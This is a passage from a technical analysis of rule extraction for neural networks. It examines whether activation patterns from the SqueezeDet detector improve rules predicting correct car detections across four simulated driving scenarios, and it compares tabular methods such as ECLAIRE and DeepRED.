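| (4, 3) | on | on | off | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | yes |

Their tree splits on *N*<sub>1,1</sub> first. Only one input has this neuron off, and it is not in class 1. Of the other four inputs, the two with *N*<sub>1,2</sub> off are both in class 1, which gives the pattern {*N*<sub>1,1</sub> on, *N*<sub>1,2</sub> off} again. The two with *N*<sub>1,2</sub> on belong to different classes, so that path is impure and the method discards it.

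A pattern learned this way holds for the data but not necessarily for all inputs. For example, a learner that used the Gini index would split on *N*<sub>1,2</sub> first, because this reduces the index by 0.213, compared with 0.18 for *N*<sub>1,1</sub>. It would then stop at the shorter pattern {*N*<sub>1,2</sub> off}, which fits all five inputs. But the input (−1, 0) also satisfies that pattern, and both of its scores are zero, so class 1 doesn't win. Gopinath and colleagues therefore call learned patterns "likely" properties until a proof or a test on held-out data supports them.

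The pattern {*N*<sub>1,1</sub> on, *N*<sub>1,2</sub> off} holds for two of the five inputs (40%) and for two of the three inputs in class 1 (67%). Both figures are called support. Gopinath and colleagues define support as a share of all inputs, while Kim and colleagues report it as a share of the inputs with a specific label. If a label is rare, support for that label can be high even when the pattern rarely occurs.

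*N*<sub>1,2</sub> is on for the third input in class 1, (1, 0). So the first layer separates two routes to the same prediction, as the white-box argument requires. The second layer loses this distinction, because *N*<sub>2,1</sub> is on for all three inputs in class 1 and off for the other two. The equations show that, for any input, the network predicts class 1 exactly when *N*<sub>2,1</sub> is on. A pattern in that layer therefore has the widest possible coverage but only repeats the prediction.

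On/off states are also rather coarse. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same states in the first layer but different classes, because *N*<sub>1,2</sub> outputs 1 for the first and 7 for the second. A condition such as "*N*<sub>1,2</sub> is at most 4" would distinguish them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a maintained tool that allows such thresholds. The tool also accepts "the network's answer is right" as a post-condition and lets users supply their own labels for networks that aren't classifiers.

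In the tool's demonstration on handwritten digits, one rule used on/off states from a layer of 32 neurons. On held-out images, it identified correctly recognised 2s with 94.7% precision and 18.4% recall. Another rule used thresholds from the final layer of ten neurons and identified correctly recognised 5s with 100% precision and 78.2% recall on held-out images. The thresholds may have helped, but high recall is also expected from the final layer because it holds the ten digit scores.

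### From patterns to new labels

Kim and colleagues apply these patterns to SqueezeDet in their white-box step. They considered the network's three max-pooling layers, which shrink their input by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. They saw these layers as natural places to divide the network, and the layers are small enough to make learning patterns practical. They used max-pooling layer 5 and found that its patterns correlated strongly with correct and incorrect detections.

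Max-pooling neurons, like ReLU neurons, can count as on when their output is above zero. Gopinath and colleagues learned patterns of these on/off states at the first max-pooling layer of a convolutional digit classifier. They kept the patterns with at least 98% accuracy on validation images and stopped the network early whenever an image satisfied one. This cut running time by 22%, while accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 99.03%. For many images, then, the on/off states at an early layer were enough to predict the final answer.

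Kim and colleagues run the images through SqueezeDet and record which neurons in the chosen layer are on. They then train a decision tree to find patterns in these states that fit the labels "correct" and "incorrect". They keep the pattern most strongly correlated with correct detections and the one most strongly correlated with incorrect detections.

The next step is label augmentation. Each correct image that satisfies the "correct" pattern gets a new label, and the remaining correct images get another. The incorrect images divide in the same way according to the "incorrect" pattern. Suppose that 130 of 200 images are correct, and that the "correct" pattern holds for 90 of the 130. Suppose also that the "incorrect" pattern holds for 20 of the 70 failures. The two original labels become four:

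| Original label | Satisfies the pattern for that label | New label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | yes | correct, with pattern | 90 |
| correct | no | correct, without pattern | 40 |
| incorrect | yes | incorrect, with pattern | 20 |
| incorrect | no | incorrect, without pattern | 50 |

The decision trees and anchors then learn to predict the new labels from the scene features alone, so the final rules don't refer to neurons. An engineer can apply these rules to a planned scene without running the detector.

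A rule for one of the new labels also works as a rule for the original one. Suppose 100 images satisfy a rule for "correct, with pattern". Of these, 70 have that label, 20 are correct without the pattern, and 10 are incorrect. The rule's precision is 70% for the new label and 90% for "correct". Precision for "correct" can never be the lower of the two, because every image with the new label is a correct detection. Recall is more likely to suffer, because the learner isn't rewarded for covering correct images without the pattern.

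Kim and colleagues expected the method to work because images that share a pattern should have more in common than correct images in general. This is plausible, but their selection method doesn't ensure it, because they choose the pattern for its agreement with the label, not for its ability to separate different routes to a correct detection. If most correct images follow one route, the best pattern may pick out those images and leave a mixed remainder. That would still help the learner, which could find what the typical successes have in common without also having to cover the odd ones. If the pattern instead depends on the stray pedestrians that the feature vector omits, the split only leaves the learner with fewer examples per label.

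### Comparisons on tabular data

Researchers have compared rule extraction with and without internal activations on tabular data, where the network's input is a short list of numbers and the rules use those same numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, tested several methods on six tasks. Their black-box method, PedC5.0, replaces the true labels with the network's predictions, then uses C5.0, a standard tree learner, to learn rules from the inputs.

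DeepRED, one of the white-box methods, works backwards through the network. It first learns rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. It then replaces each condition in those rules with rules about the layer before, and repeats this until the conditions refer only to the inputs. The number of rules can grow very quickly. If a rule has three conditions and each one needs four rules to replace it, combining them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules after a single step.

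ECLAIRE, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from the activations. It then treats the whole "if" part of each rule as a yes-or-no label and learns rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. If this takes four rules, those four replace the original one. Kim and colleagues also turn a condition on neurons into a label and learn to predict it from readable features. The main difference is that ECLAIRE does this for every rule at every layer and combines the results by majority vote.

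The table compares ECLAIRE with the black-box method. Accuracy is agreement with the true labels, and fidelity is agreement with the network. The figures are averages over five test runs.

| Task | Accuracy, black-box | Accuracy, ECLAIRE | Fidelity, black-box | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Rules, black-box | Rules, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 52.6% | 91.8% | 53.0% | 91.4% | 1 | 87 |
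| MB-ER (breast cancer) | 92.7% | 94.1% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 22 | 48 |
| MB-HIST (breast cancer) | 87.9% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 13 | 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 82.8% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 58 | 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 91.5% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 151 | 1,485 |
| Letters (26 classes) | 60.8% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 55.7% | 468 | 1,219 |

ECLAIRE's fidelity is higher than the black-box method's on five of the six tasks, but the gain is at most two percentage points except on XOR. ECLAIRE also needs at least twice as many rules on every task, and about ten times as many on MiniBooNE. DeepRED has access to the network's layers too, but it did worse than ECLAIRE. It beat the black-box method's fidelity only on XOR, where it reached 88.1% with over 9,000 rules. On Letters its fidelity was 4.1%, close to guessing among 26 classes, because the researchers had to prune it heavily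 to finish within six hours.

Part of ECLAIRE's gain may not come from the activations. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare its use of several layers to a random forest, which gains reliability by combining many trees. A black-box method could also combine several rule sets, though PedC5.0 didn't. ECLAIRE's fidelity on Letters also rose from 55.7% to 64.7%, above the black-box method's, when the researchers let it use the input features alongside the hidden layers.

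The XOR task resembles the day-and-night example. Each case has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Neither of those two numbers predicts the label on its own, so C5.0 found no useful split and returned an empty rule. The network had learned the task with 96.6% accuracy, and its hidden layers provided intermediate labels that a tree could predict. The data set has 1,000 cases, close to the 950 training scenes per scenario that Kim and colleagues had.

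However, the 39-point gap in the earlier experiment depends partly on the choice of tree learner. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) used the same XOR design, and an ordinary decision tree from the Weka toolkit reached 84.4%, about ten points below the paper's white-box method at 94%. On a harder version, in which the label depends on three numbers, the tree fell to 52.3%, while the white-box method still reached 83.4%. Activations seem to help most when several features matter only in combination.

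xDNN(ASP) also works backwards from the last hidden layer, but it keeps the conditions on neurons as steps in a logic program instead of replacing them. This prevents the explosion in DeepRED, at the price of a final program full of neurons. Trieu and Son concede that such a program may be hard to inspect by eye, and they give no rule counts. Their fidelity measure is also weaker than the usual one. It compares the program's accuracy with the network's, so a program that made its mistakes on entirely different cases could still score well.

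More recent methods have largely removed the penalty in rule counts. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) selects the neurons that best distinguish each class, learns rules over them and translates these neurons into conditions on the inputs. On MAGIC it needed six rules, with 84.6% accuracy and 90.8% fidelity. The black-box method needed 58 rules and was less accurate and less faithful. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 84.4% accuracy on the same task with 44 rules, but the paper has no black-box comparison. Rule counts can make the rules from both methods look simpler than they are, because a single condition in NEUROLOGIC may combine several inputs in a formula, and a condition in Bern2Edge limits a weighted sum of inputs.

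### How far this carries over to detectors

These results make it reasonable to expect some benefit from activations, especially where success depends on combinations of conditions. But the results come from small, fully connected networks, which had at most five hidden layers in the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. Geng and colleagues note that most earlier extractors don't extend to convolutional networks such as SqueezeDet.

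Tabular extractors also have a different target: they predict the network's output, whereas rules for testing a detector predict whether its output is correct. The hidden layers necessarily contain what determines the output, because the later layers receive no other input. They may also contain information related to errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Two images could produce identical activations at a layer through which all the information passes, and the detector would then return identical boxes for both. Those boxes could be right for one image and wrong for the other, for example if only one contains a distant car that left no trace in the activations.

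Another difficulty may be a shortage of examples. ECLAIRE failed on Letters, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that, with 26 classes, each condition on the neurons applied to so few cases that the tree learner had trouble predicting it. Detectors usually have only two labels, but one of them can be rare. In Kim and colleagues' fourth scenario, the 950 training images would include only about 100 failures, and label augmentation splits those failures into two groups.

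## Does internal information improve rules about correct detections?

Kim and colleagues (CVPR 2020) compared rules for correct detection learned with and without a convolutional detector's activations. They used both decision trees and anchors in each of four driving scenarios. The most precise rule in every scenario came from the white-box method, which uses activations, though most of the margins were small. Adding activations mainly produced broader rules with decision trees, while anchors became more precise but often covered fewer scenes.

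### The four scenarios

The detector was SqueezeDet. *SqueezeDet* (2016) describes it as a small, low-power network, originally trained to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians in real street images. Kim and colleagues trained it on 10,000 game images showing one to four cars at many places on the map. For the tests, they chose four fixed places and wrote a Scenic program for each. Each scenario is numbered by how many cars it contains, not counting the ego car.

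Scenario 1 is the striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. One car crosses it to join or leave the highway at the last moment.

Scenario 2 has two cars at a T-junction. Kim, Gopinath and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement that one car is meant to partly hide the other. The program places the first car at a random visible spot. It places the second 2 to 3 metres to the left or right of the first and 1 to 3 metres closer to or farther from the camera, so either car can be in front.

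In scenario 3, three cars merge into the ego car's lane in a line. The nearest is always 6.5 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the left, angled 40 to 50 degrees to the road. The other two are in front of it, with gaps of 1.2 to 1.5 metres. Kim and colleagues chose a spot where the sun rises straight ahead, so that early scenes would have glare.

Scenario 4 has four cars. The nearest, 8 to 9 metres ahead, is switching abruptly into the ego car's lane at an angle of 30 to 50 degrees. Another, about 20 metres ahead in the oncoming lane, has drifted slightly over the yellow line. The other two are in the background, one of them 30 to 40 metres away. The program gives every position relative to the ego car because the game provides no map of its lanes.

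SqueezeDet did worst in scenario 3 and best in scenario 4. The crowded fourth scenario looks easiest partly because the F1 threshold allows one error when there are four cars but none when there are only one or two.

Each scenario had 950 training and 950 test images. The anchor search used at most 50 training images per label. This gave the white-box method a small advantage because it has two labels for correct detection instead of one, so it could search from up to twice as many correct images.

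### Precision and F1 on the test images

This table gives the precision of the best rule from each method, with averages added.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 65.3% | 72.3% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 72.2% |
| Tree, black-box | 84.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 95.0% | 84.0% |
| Tree, white-box | 82.6% | 82.3% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
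| Anchor, black-box | 72.7% | 81.1% | 65.2% | 92.8% | 78.0% |
| Anchor, white-box | 89.4% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 85.8% |

All sixteen rules have higher precision than the base rate, so a few scene features give some information about when SqueezeDet works. The most precise rule is the white-box anchor in scenarios 1 and 3 and the white-box tree in scenarios 2 and 4. The best white-box rule is more precise than the best black-box rule by 5.1 percentage points in scenario 1, 1.2 in scenario 2, 0.7 in scenario 3 and 1.2 in scenario 4.

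The F1 scores are less consistent. The first row is calculated from the base rates for the empty rule, which predicts "correct" for every scene.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any scene at all | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.945 | 0.83 |
| Tree, black-box | 0.723 | 0.342 | 0.631 | 0.622 | 0.58 |
| Tree, white-box | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.601 | 0.778 | 0.70 |
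| Anchor, black-box | 0.361 | 0.457 | 0.302 | 0.438 | 0.39 |
| Anchor, white-box | 0.520 | 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.438 | 0.32 |

With activations, the average F1 for trees rises from 0.58 to 0.70, while precision barely changes. For anchors, average precision rises by about eight points, but F1 falls from 0.39 to 0.32. These averages only partly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that activations helped improve both precision and F1 for both learners. In scenario 4, the two anchor methods have identical scores on both measures, so they probably found the same rule.

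No rule in the table reaches the F1 of the empty rule, so F1 alone isn't enough to judge whether one rule is more informative than another. The rules can still be useful despite their lower F1.

### What happened to recall

Kim and colleagues don't publish the recall *R* of these rules, but it follows from their precision *P* and F1 score *F*:

*R* = *FP* / (2*P* − *F*).

In scenario 2, the black-box tree's recall is 0.342 × 0.778 / (1.556 − 0.342), or about 0.22, and the white-box tree's is about 0.60. Using activations therefore nearly tripled the share of correct detections that the rule covered, and raised precision by 4.5 points. No other tree or anchor gained as much in recall.

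The result for anchors was reversed in scenario 3, where precision rose from 65.2% to 79.4% but recall fell from about 0.20 to 0.08. In scenario 2, the white-box anchor gained 0.6 points of precision and lost two thirds of its recall. A tester would be unlikely to accept that trade, but the selection procedure still selects the more precise anchor because it compares coverage only when precision is equal.

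Recall also gives the number of test images that satisfy each rule, since the number of correct images is known from the base rate. With that number, it is possible to score the rules on a measure that doesn't favour the empty rule. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024), which compares tools for predicting whether a network's answer is right, adopts the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for this reason. It runs from −1 to 1, and random predictions score 0. For a rule with precision *P* that covers a share *c* of the images, in a test set with base rate *b*, it simplifies to

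MCC = (*P* − *b*) √(*c* / (1 − *c*)) / √(*b*(1 − *b*)).

A rule therefore scores well if it beats the base rate by a wide margin and covers many images. All the figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, F1 and base rates.

| Scenario and learner | Recall, black-box | Recall, white-box | Images covered, black-box | Images covered, white-box | MCC, black-box | MCC, white-box |
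|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tree | 63% | 65% | 466 | 488 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2, tree | 22% | 60% | 194 | 503 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3, tree | 53% | 49% | 392 | 361 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4, tree | 46% | 65% | 414 | 578 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 1, anchor | 24% | 37% | 205 | 254 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 2, anchor | 32% | 11% | 269 | 89 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3, anchor | 20% | 8% | 177 | 61 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 4, anchor | 29% | 29% | 263 | 263 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

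With activations, both learners improved on this measure on average, trees from 0.23 to 0.29 and anchors from 0.08 to 0.13. These results are closer to the paper's summary than the F1 scores are, but the averages depend on a few large changes. The trees improved in scenarios 2 and 4 and got slightly worse in the other two. Most of the anchors' gain came from scenario 1, and they got worse in scenario 2.

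The table assumes that Kim and colleagues scored the white-box rules against the original label "correct", not the split labels. Their comparison with the base rates suggests this, and the winning rule in scenario 4 provides a check because it requires only that the nearest car be one of eight models. The source code of Scenic's interface to the game gives 13 models equal probability and never selects the fourteenth, the bus, so about 62% of scenes should satisfy the rule. The calculation gives 61% if the scores refer to "correct", and about 50% if they refer to "correct, with pattern".

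The check works less well in scenario 2. The winning rule requires a time of 7:30 or later, which keeps seven eighths of the scenes, and one of eight models for the first car. Together these conditions keep at most 54% of scenes. The calculated coverage is 53%, which would mean that the rule's weather and distance conditions exclude almost no scenes, so the true recall is probably lower than 60%. Still, if those two conditions removed a fifth of the remaining scenes, recall would be about 49%, more than twice the black-box figure.

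### How much of the gain could be chance

A precision measured on a few hundred images has a sampling error. If a rule with precision *P* covers *n* images, the standard error of its precision is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two rules' precisions is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. As a rough guide, a difference of less than twice this value could easily be due to chance.

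For the anchors in scenario 1, the standard errors are 3.1 points for the black-box rule (72.7% on about 205 images) and 1.9 points for the white-box rule (89.4% on about 254). The difference between the rules is 16.7 points, more than four times the combined standard error of 3.7 points, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain it.

For the trees in scenario 4, precision rises from 95.0% on about 414 images to 96.2% on about 578. The combined standard error is 1.3 points, slightly more than the gain of 1.2. This white-box rule holds the record for its scenario, but another 950 images could well reverse the order. (The formula treats the two rules as if they had separate test images. They shared the same 950, so some of the error cancels, and the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller.)

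The best white-box rule has higher precision than the best black-box rule in all four scenarios. By the same calculation, its lead is two standard errors in scenario 1 and less than one in the other three. If the methods were equally good, the white-box method would win all four by luck one time in sixteen. This suggests an advantage in precision, but four scenarios are too few to show that it is general.

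The results are also uncertain because Kim and colleagues appear to have chosen the rules using the same test images they scored them on. Kim's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming*, has a chapter on this experiment but mentions no third set of images.

The measured precision of the best-scoring of 50 equally good rules will typically exceed its true precision by a little over two standard errors, which is about four points for the white-box anchor in scenario 1. Deducting four points from that rule and none from its black-box counterpart still leaves a gap of more than 12 points. But the same deduction would remove most of its five-point lead over the black-box tree. So activations very probably helped the anchor method in scenario 1, but it is much less certain that they produced a better rule than a tester could have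 had without them.

Selection can't easily explain why the tree rules in scenario 2 were broader. Kim and colleagues chose rules for precision, which should not have favored rules whose recall was high by chance. The benefit of internal information therefore looks real here, but these scores don't show whether it came from the content of the patterns or from giving the learner more labels.

Kim's thesis does not correct the results. It reprints the same precision and F1 figures and repeats the claim that both improved for both learners. The conference paper calls the winning rules the best in both precision and recall, while the thesis calls them the best in precision. The thesis is right, because the winning rule in scenario 3 has the lowest recall of the four. The 2025 tool paper by Gopinath and colleagues, two of whom worked on this experiment, does not repeat the comparison. It covers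 rules for correct answers from an image-and-text model's activations, without a black-box alternative.

### What the winning rules explain

A precise rule may still be a poor explanation. The winning rule in scenario 1, "x coordinate at least −198.1", contains nothing a driver would recognise. In Scenic, Fremont and colleagues measure positions in metres, with x increasing towards the east. The program puts the ego car at x = −209.091, so the rule requires the other car to be at least 10.99 metres farther east, and therefore at least that far away.

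The reverse doesn't follow from the numbers, because a car could be 15 metres away but mostly to the north or south. Kim and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent at this spot, which would be roughly true if the island runs east from the camera. However, their rule for failures in the same scenario limits both x and distance, so the two are evidently not interchangeable. The learner could have used distance here, but the rule it produced uses x. The coordinate may have carried extra information, for instance about the background, or it may have fitted these images slightly better.

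The rule as written holds only for this camera position. Every visible car satisfies the condition in scenario 2, where the ego car is at x = 123.757, but none does in scenario 3, where it is at x = −576.5. Kim writes in the thesis that the camera was deliberately fixed because more variation would have added noise and required more images. To use the rule elsewhere, a tester has to restate it as "more than 11 metres away" and test it again.

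The restated rule agrees with earlier evidence. In the paper that introduced Scenic, Fremont and colleagues investigated one image in which a SqueezeDet trained on the same game reported a single car as three. They generated sets of 150 images, each set keeping some features of the scene fixed and varying the others. The detector's precision was 58.9% when they kept the viewing angle but let the car be anywhere, and 52.4% when they also kept the car close. They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with images of close cars, and precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%.

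So experiments that used no activations had already shown that closeness was a problem for this type of detector, although a person had to choose each variation. In every variation, the detector found at least 98.6% of the cars, and its low precision came from extra boxes. With one car in the scene, a single extra box is enough for the label "incorrect". SqueezeDet may therefore be detecting nearby cars and reporting them more than once, so the rule in scenario 1 doesn't show that it misses them.

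In scenario 2, the white-box tree's rule has conditions on the hour, the weather, and the first car's distance and model. The best rule for failures has the same hour and weather conditions, so only distance and model can separate success from failure in those scenes. The first car must be at least 11.3 metres away, and the second is never more than about 4.2 metres from it, so both cars are at least 7 metres from the camera. The cut-off is close to the one in scenario 1, which is set at a different place on the map. This is some evidence that distance itself matters, and not just the position on one island.

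The rule for scenario 3 is harder to believe. It requires the nearest car's paint to have a red value of at least 74.5 (on a scale from 0 to 255) and a heading of at least 220.3 degrees. If the game's colours are uniformly distributed, the paint condition keeps about 71% of the scenes. The whole rule covers only about 6%, so the heading condition must keep about one scene in eleven. The program draws this heading from a range of ten degrees, so the condition keeps roughly the last degree of the range.

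A car's appearance doesn't change in any obvious way within that degree. Detection may improve gradually as the car turns further, and the exact cut-off may be an accident of the data. The rule also has no condition on the hour, although Kim and colleagues chose the location for its morning glare. Both trees produced rules in this scenario that were almost as precise, at 78.7% and 78.8%, and covered about six times as many images. The paper doesn't print them because the narrow anchor was 0.6 points more precise.

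Scenario 4 has the most useful rule, which requires the nearest car to be an Asea, Baller, Blista, Buffalo, Dominator, Jackal, Ninef or Oracle. This list amounts to a condition on size, because the dimensions in the game interface show that these are both the eight narrowest and the eight shortest of the 13 models. All eight are at most 2.11 metres wide, and the other five are at least 2.26 metres wide. Scenario 2's list is nearly the same, with the larger Bison in place of the Baller.

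The scene features that Kim and colleagues describe don't include size, so the learner could express it only by naming models. Adding width and length to the table would give a shorter rule that a tester could also try on models outside the list.

The rule also divides the scenes well. SqueezeDet fails on 3.8% of the scenes that satisfy it, which make up 61% of the total, and on about 21% of the rest, by the same calculation from the published figures. A large car 8 or 9 metres ahead fills much of the image, which could cause the same trouble as the nearby cars in scenario 1. It could also hide the car 30 to 40 metres ahead, but missing only that one would still count as a correct detection. A tester could find out which explanation is right by holding the model constant, varying the distance and looking at the boxes.

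## Does the support of the decision patterns explain the difference?

Kim and colleagues found that activations improved the rules for correct detections but tended to make the rules for incorrect ones worse. They attribute both results to support, which measures how common the decision patterns were. In scenarios 1 to 4, support was 0.626, 0.651, 0.514 and 0.824 for the patterns that split the correct detections, and 0.276, 0.175, 0.234 and 0.212 for those that split the incorrect ones.

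The results of the individual scenarios fit this explanation poorly, and the two methods differed in other ways that could have produced some of the same gains. The idea is still reasonable, since a learner can't infer much about other images from a pattern that few images share.

### What the figure measures

Gopinath and colleagues measure support as a share of all inputs. Kim and colleagues describe it as "a correlation of the decision pattern to a specific label", which could mean several things.

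Support is unlikely to mean a share of all images. In scenario 4, the pattern for incorrect detections has a support of 0.212, but only 10.4% of the images are incorrect detections. Kim writes in the thesis that such a pattern, when it occurred, always meant an incorrect detection in the dataset, so it could cover at most 10.4% of the images.

Support is unlikely to mean the pattern's precision, because all four figures for correct detections are below the base rates for their scenarios. If it did, an image with the "correct" pattern would be less likely than average to be detected correctly, and nobody would choose such a pattern.

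Support therefore most likely means the share of images with the label that satisfy the pattern. This also agrees with the thesis, where Kim describes patterns with low support as covering a small proportion of the incorrectly detected images. The explanation depends on this reading. If 0.276 in scenario 1 were a share of all images, a pattern without exceptions would cover 80% of the failures, which is hardly low support.

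On this reading, we can estimate how many of the 950 training images received each new label. The table gives these estimates, assuming that correct detections were as common in training as in testing.

| Scenario | Correct, with pattern | Correct, without pattern | Incorrect, with pattern | Incorrect, without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 232 | 91 | 239 |
| 2 | 447 | 240 | 46 | 217 |
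| 3 | 301 | 285 | 85 | 279 |
| 4 | 701 | 150 | 21 | 78 |

A learner can easily find a condition that fits 21 images by chance, so it isn't surprising that activations didn't help with failures in scenario 4. But the rarity of failures matters here as much as support does. The pattern in scenario 2 has lower support but covers more than twice as many images.

### The explanation scenario by scenario

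Any benefit from the pattern must be greatest at an intermediate level of support. If every correct image satisfied the pattern, the label "correct, with pattern" would apply to the same images as "correct", and the white-box learner would have the same labels as the black-box learner. The same would happen if no image satisfied the pattern.

The two labels' splits also differ less than the difference in support implies. In scenario 4 the pattern divides the correct images 82 to 18, and in scenario 2 the other pattern divides the incorrect images 18 to 82. The splits are equally uneven and differ only in whether the larger or smaller group has the pattern. This could still matter if images with a pattern have more in common than images without it, as Kim and colleagues suppose, but support only counts the images in a group and doesn't measure how similar they are.

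The next table lists the scenarios from highest to lowest support for correct detections. It shows how much the tree's F1 score and the anchor's precision changed when the learner had the activations.

| Scenario | Support | Change in F1, trees | Change in precision, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.824 | +0.156 | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 0.651 | +0.354 | +0.6 points |
| 1 | 0.626 | +0.004 | +16.7 points |
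| 3 | 0.514 | −0.030 | +14.2 points |

For trees, the gain roughly follows support, with only the top two scenarios out of order. For anchors it runs the other way. The two large gains came with the lowest support, and the highest support brought no gain at all. (A split of 82 to 18 may simply have changed the task too little for the search to find a different rule.)

Rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.8 for trees and −0.8 for anchors, but four scenarios are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. Four scenarios can come in 24 different orders, and four of these give a correlation of at least 0.8, so two unrelated quantities would agree this well one time in six. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

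Scenarios 1 and 2 also fit this explanation poorly. Their support differs by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one standard error for groups of this size. Yet the tree's F1 score barely changed in scenario 1 and rose by 0.354 in scenario 2.

In scenarios 1 to 3, the recall of the white-box tree's rule was about 65%, 60% and 49%, close to the support of 63%, 65% and 51%. This favours the explanation, because a learner that targets the images with the pattern could well produce a rule that covers about as many images. However, the black-box trees reached a recall of 63% and 53% in scenarios 1 and 3 without any pattern, so among these three scenarios the support could explain a gain only in scenario 2. Recall also rose in scenario 4, but it stayed well below the support.

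The incorrect detections fit this explanation even less well. Scenario 2 has the lowest support, so activations should have helped least there, but it is the only scenario in which the white-box failure rule beat the black-box one with both trees and anchors.

That leaves the broad contrast between the two labels. Support was higher for correct detections, and activations helped more with them. But the labels differ in other ways too. Correct detections were between 1.6 and 8.6 times as common as incorrect ones, so the learner had more examples of them whether or not it used patterns. Kim and colleagues also evaluated the rules for correct detections on the existing test images and the rules for failures on newly generated ones.

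### What new information could the activations bring?

Suppose the game always rendered the same scene in the same way. The feature vector *f* would determine the image *g*(*f*), the image would determine the activations, and the activations would determine whether the pattern σ holds. The pattern would then be a function of the scene features,

σ(*g*(*f*)),

just as the label *e*(*h*(*g*(*f*))) is. It could not contain any fact about the scene that is missing from *f*. The activations could then only make the best rule easier to find.

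For a decision tree, it is possible to work out when a pattern does this. Suppose a candidate split sends a share *w* of the images to one side and 1 − *w* to the other. Let *d*<sub>*k*</sub> be the share of label *k* on the first side minus its share on the second. The reduction in the Gini index is then

Δ*I* = *w*(1 − *w*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *d*<sub>*k*</sub>².

Splitting the label "correct" in two splits its difference *d* into two parts that add up to *d*. The sum of squares goes down if the parts have the same sign and up if they have opposite signs. In the earlier day-and-night example, the differences between far and near scenes were +50 points for "correct A" and −50 points for "correct B", so they cancelled under the single label "correct".

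A pattern therefore makes a split easier to find if it separates successes that depend on a scene feature in opposite ways. Support matters only because a very small group can't contribute a large difference. A pattern shared by 80% of the correct images doesn't help the tree if the remaining 20% depend on distance, weather and every other scene feature in the same way as the 80%.

In practice, the game added pedestrians that the feature vector doesn't record, so the activations could contain information that the scene features don't. Kim and colleagues suspect these pedestrians are why anchors did no better than trees on failures in scenario 2. In the thesis, Kim says only that the changes in the background may have affected perception. The white-box tree's gain on correct detections was also largest in scenario 2, which fits the idea that the extra information helped.

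It is hard to see how a rule could use it, though, because the rule can't mention pedestrians. Suppose there are 100 far scenes and 100 near ones, and pedestrians cause 15 failures in each group. Another 30 near scenes fail because the car is too close. Splitting the scenes by distance reduces the Gini index by 0.045. The reduction would be the same if a pattern gave all the pedestrian failures their own label, because they are equally common in both groups.

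The tester would do better to remove those 30 images, which would raise the reduction to 0.062, although the learned rule would then apply only to scenes where no pedestrian interferes. Label augmentation keeps them in the data. So extra information about the image doesn't necessarily help a learner whose rules can only describe the recorded features.

A tester could measure how much the feature vector leaves out by rendering every vector twice and counting how often the label changes. If the label never changed, unrecorded details would be unlikely to matter.

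Changing the simulator might not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues hoped that CARLA would give them deterministic control, but Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found that CARLA varies too. They repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians and measured how far each one's path strayed from its average. The deviation reached 59 centimetres under some conditions. It stayed within their one-centimetre tolerance only when the load on the computer was 75% or less and they stopped each run at the first collision.

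Still images should suffer less from this, because small differences in movement have little time to build up. But Chance and colleagues also explain that a game engine may draw a frame between two physics updates and extrapolate the positions, which they warn could affect tests of perception.

### Would any split have helped?

The white-box method also changed how much the learner searched and how it weighted the images. The method had two labels for correct detections, so its anchor search could start from up to 100 correct images, twice as many as the black-box search could.

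If both methods drew their candidate rules from the same pool, the method with twice as many candidates would find the best one two times in three. The white-box anchors were more precise in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. If the two methods were equally good, the white-box anchors would win all three untied scenarios 12.5% of the time with the same number of candidates as the other method, and about 30% of the time with twice as many.

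But this can't easily explain the largest gain. The winning anchor in scenario 1 has a single condition and covers about 37% of the correct detections, so about 18 of the 50 images in the black-box search should have satisfied it. The search had many chances to find this rule or a similar one, so more starting images would probably not have changed the result. A more likely cause is the random forest that stood in for the detector, because it had to learn different labels in the white-box version.

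The trees used different label weights, but Kim and colleagues don't give the values. If they balanced the four white-box labels completely, each of the 21 incorrect images with the pattern in scenario 4 counted about 33 times as much as a correct image with the pattern. In the black-box version, the ratio would have been only 8.6. So the weights alone could have produced a different tree.

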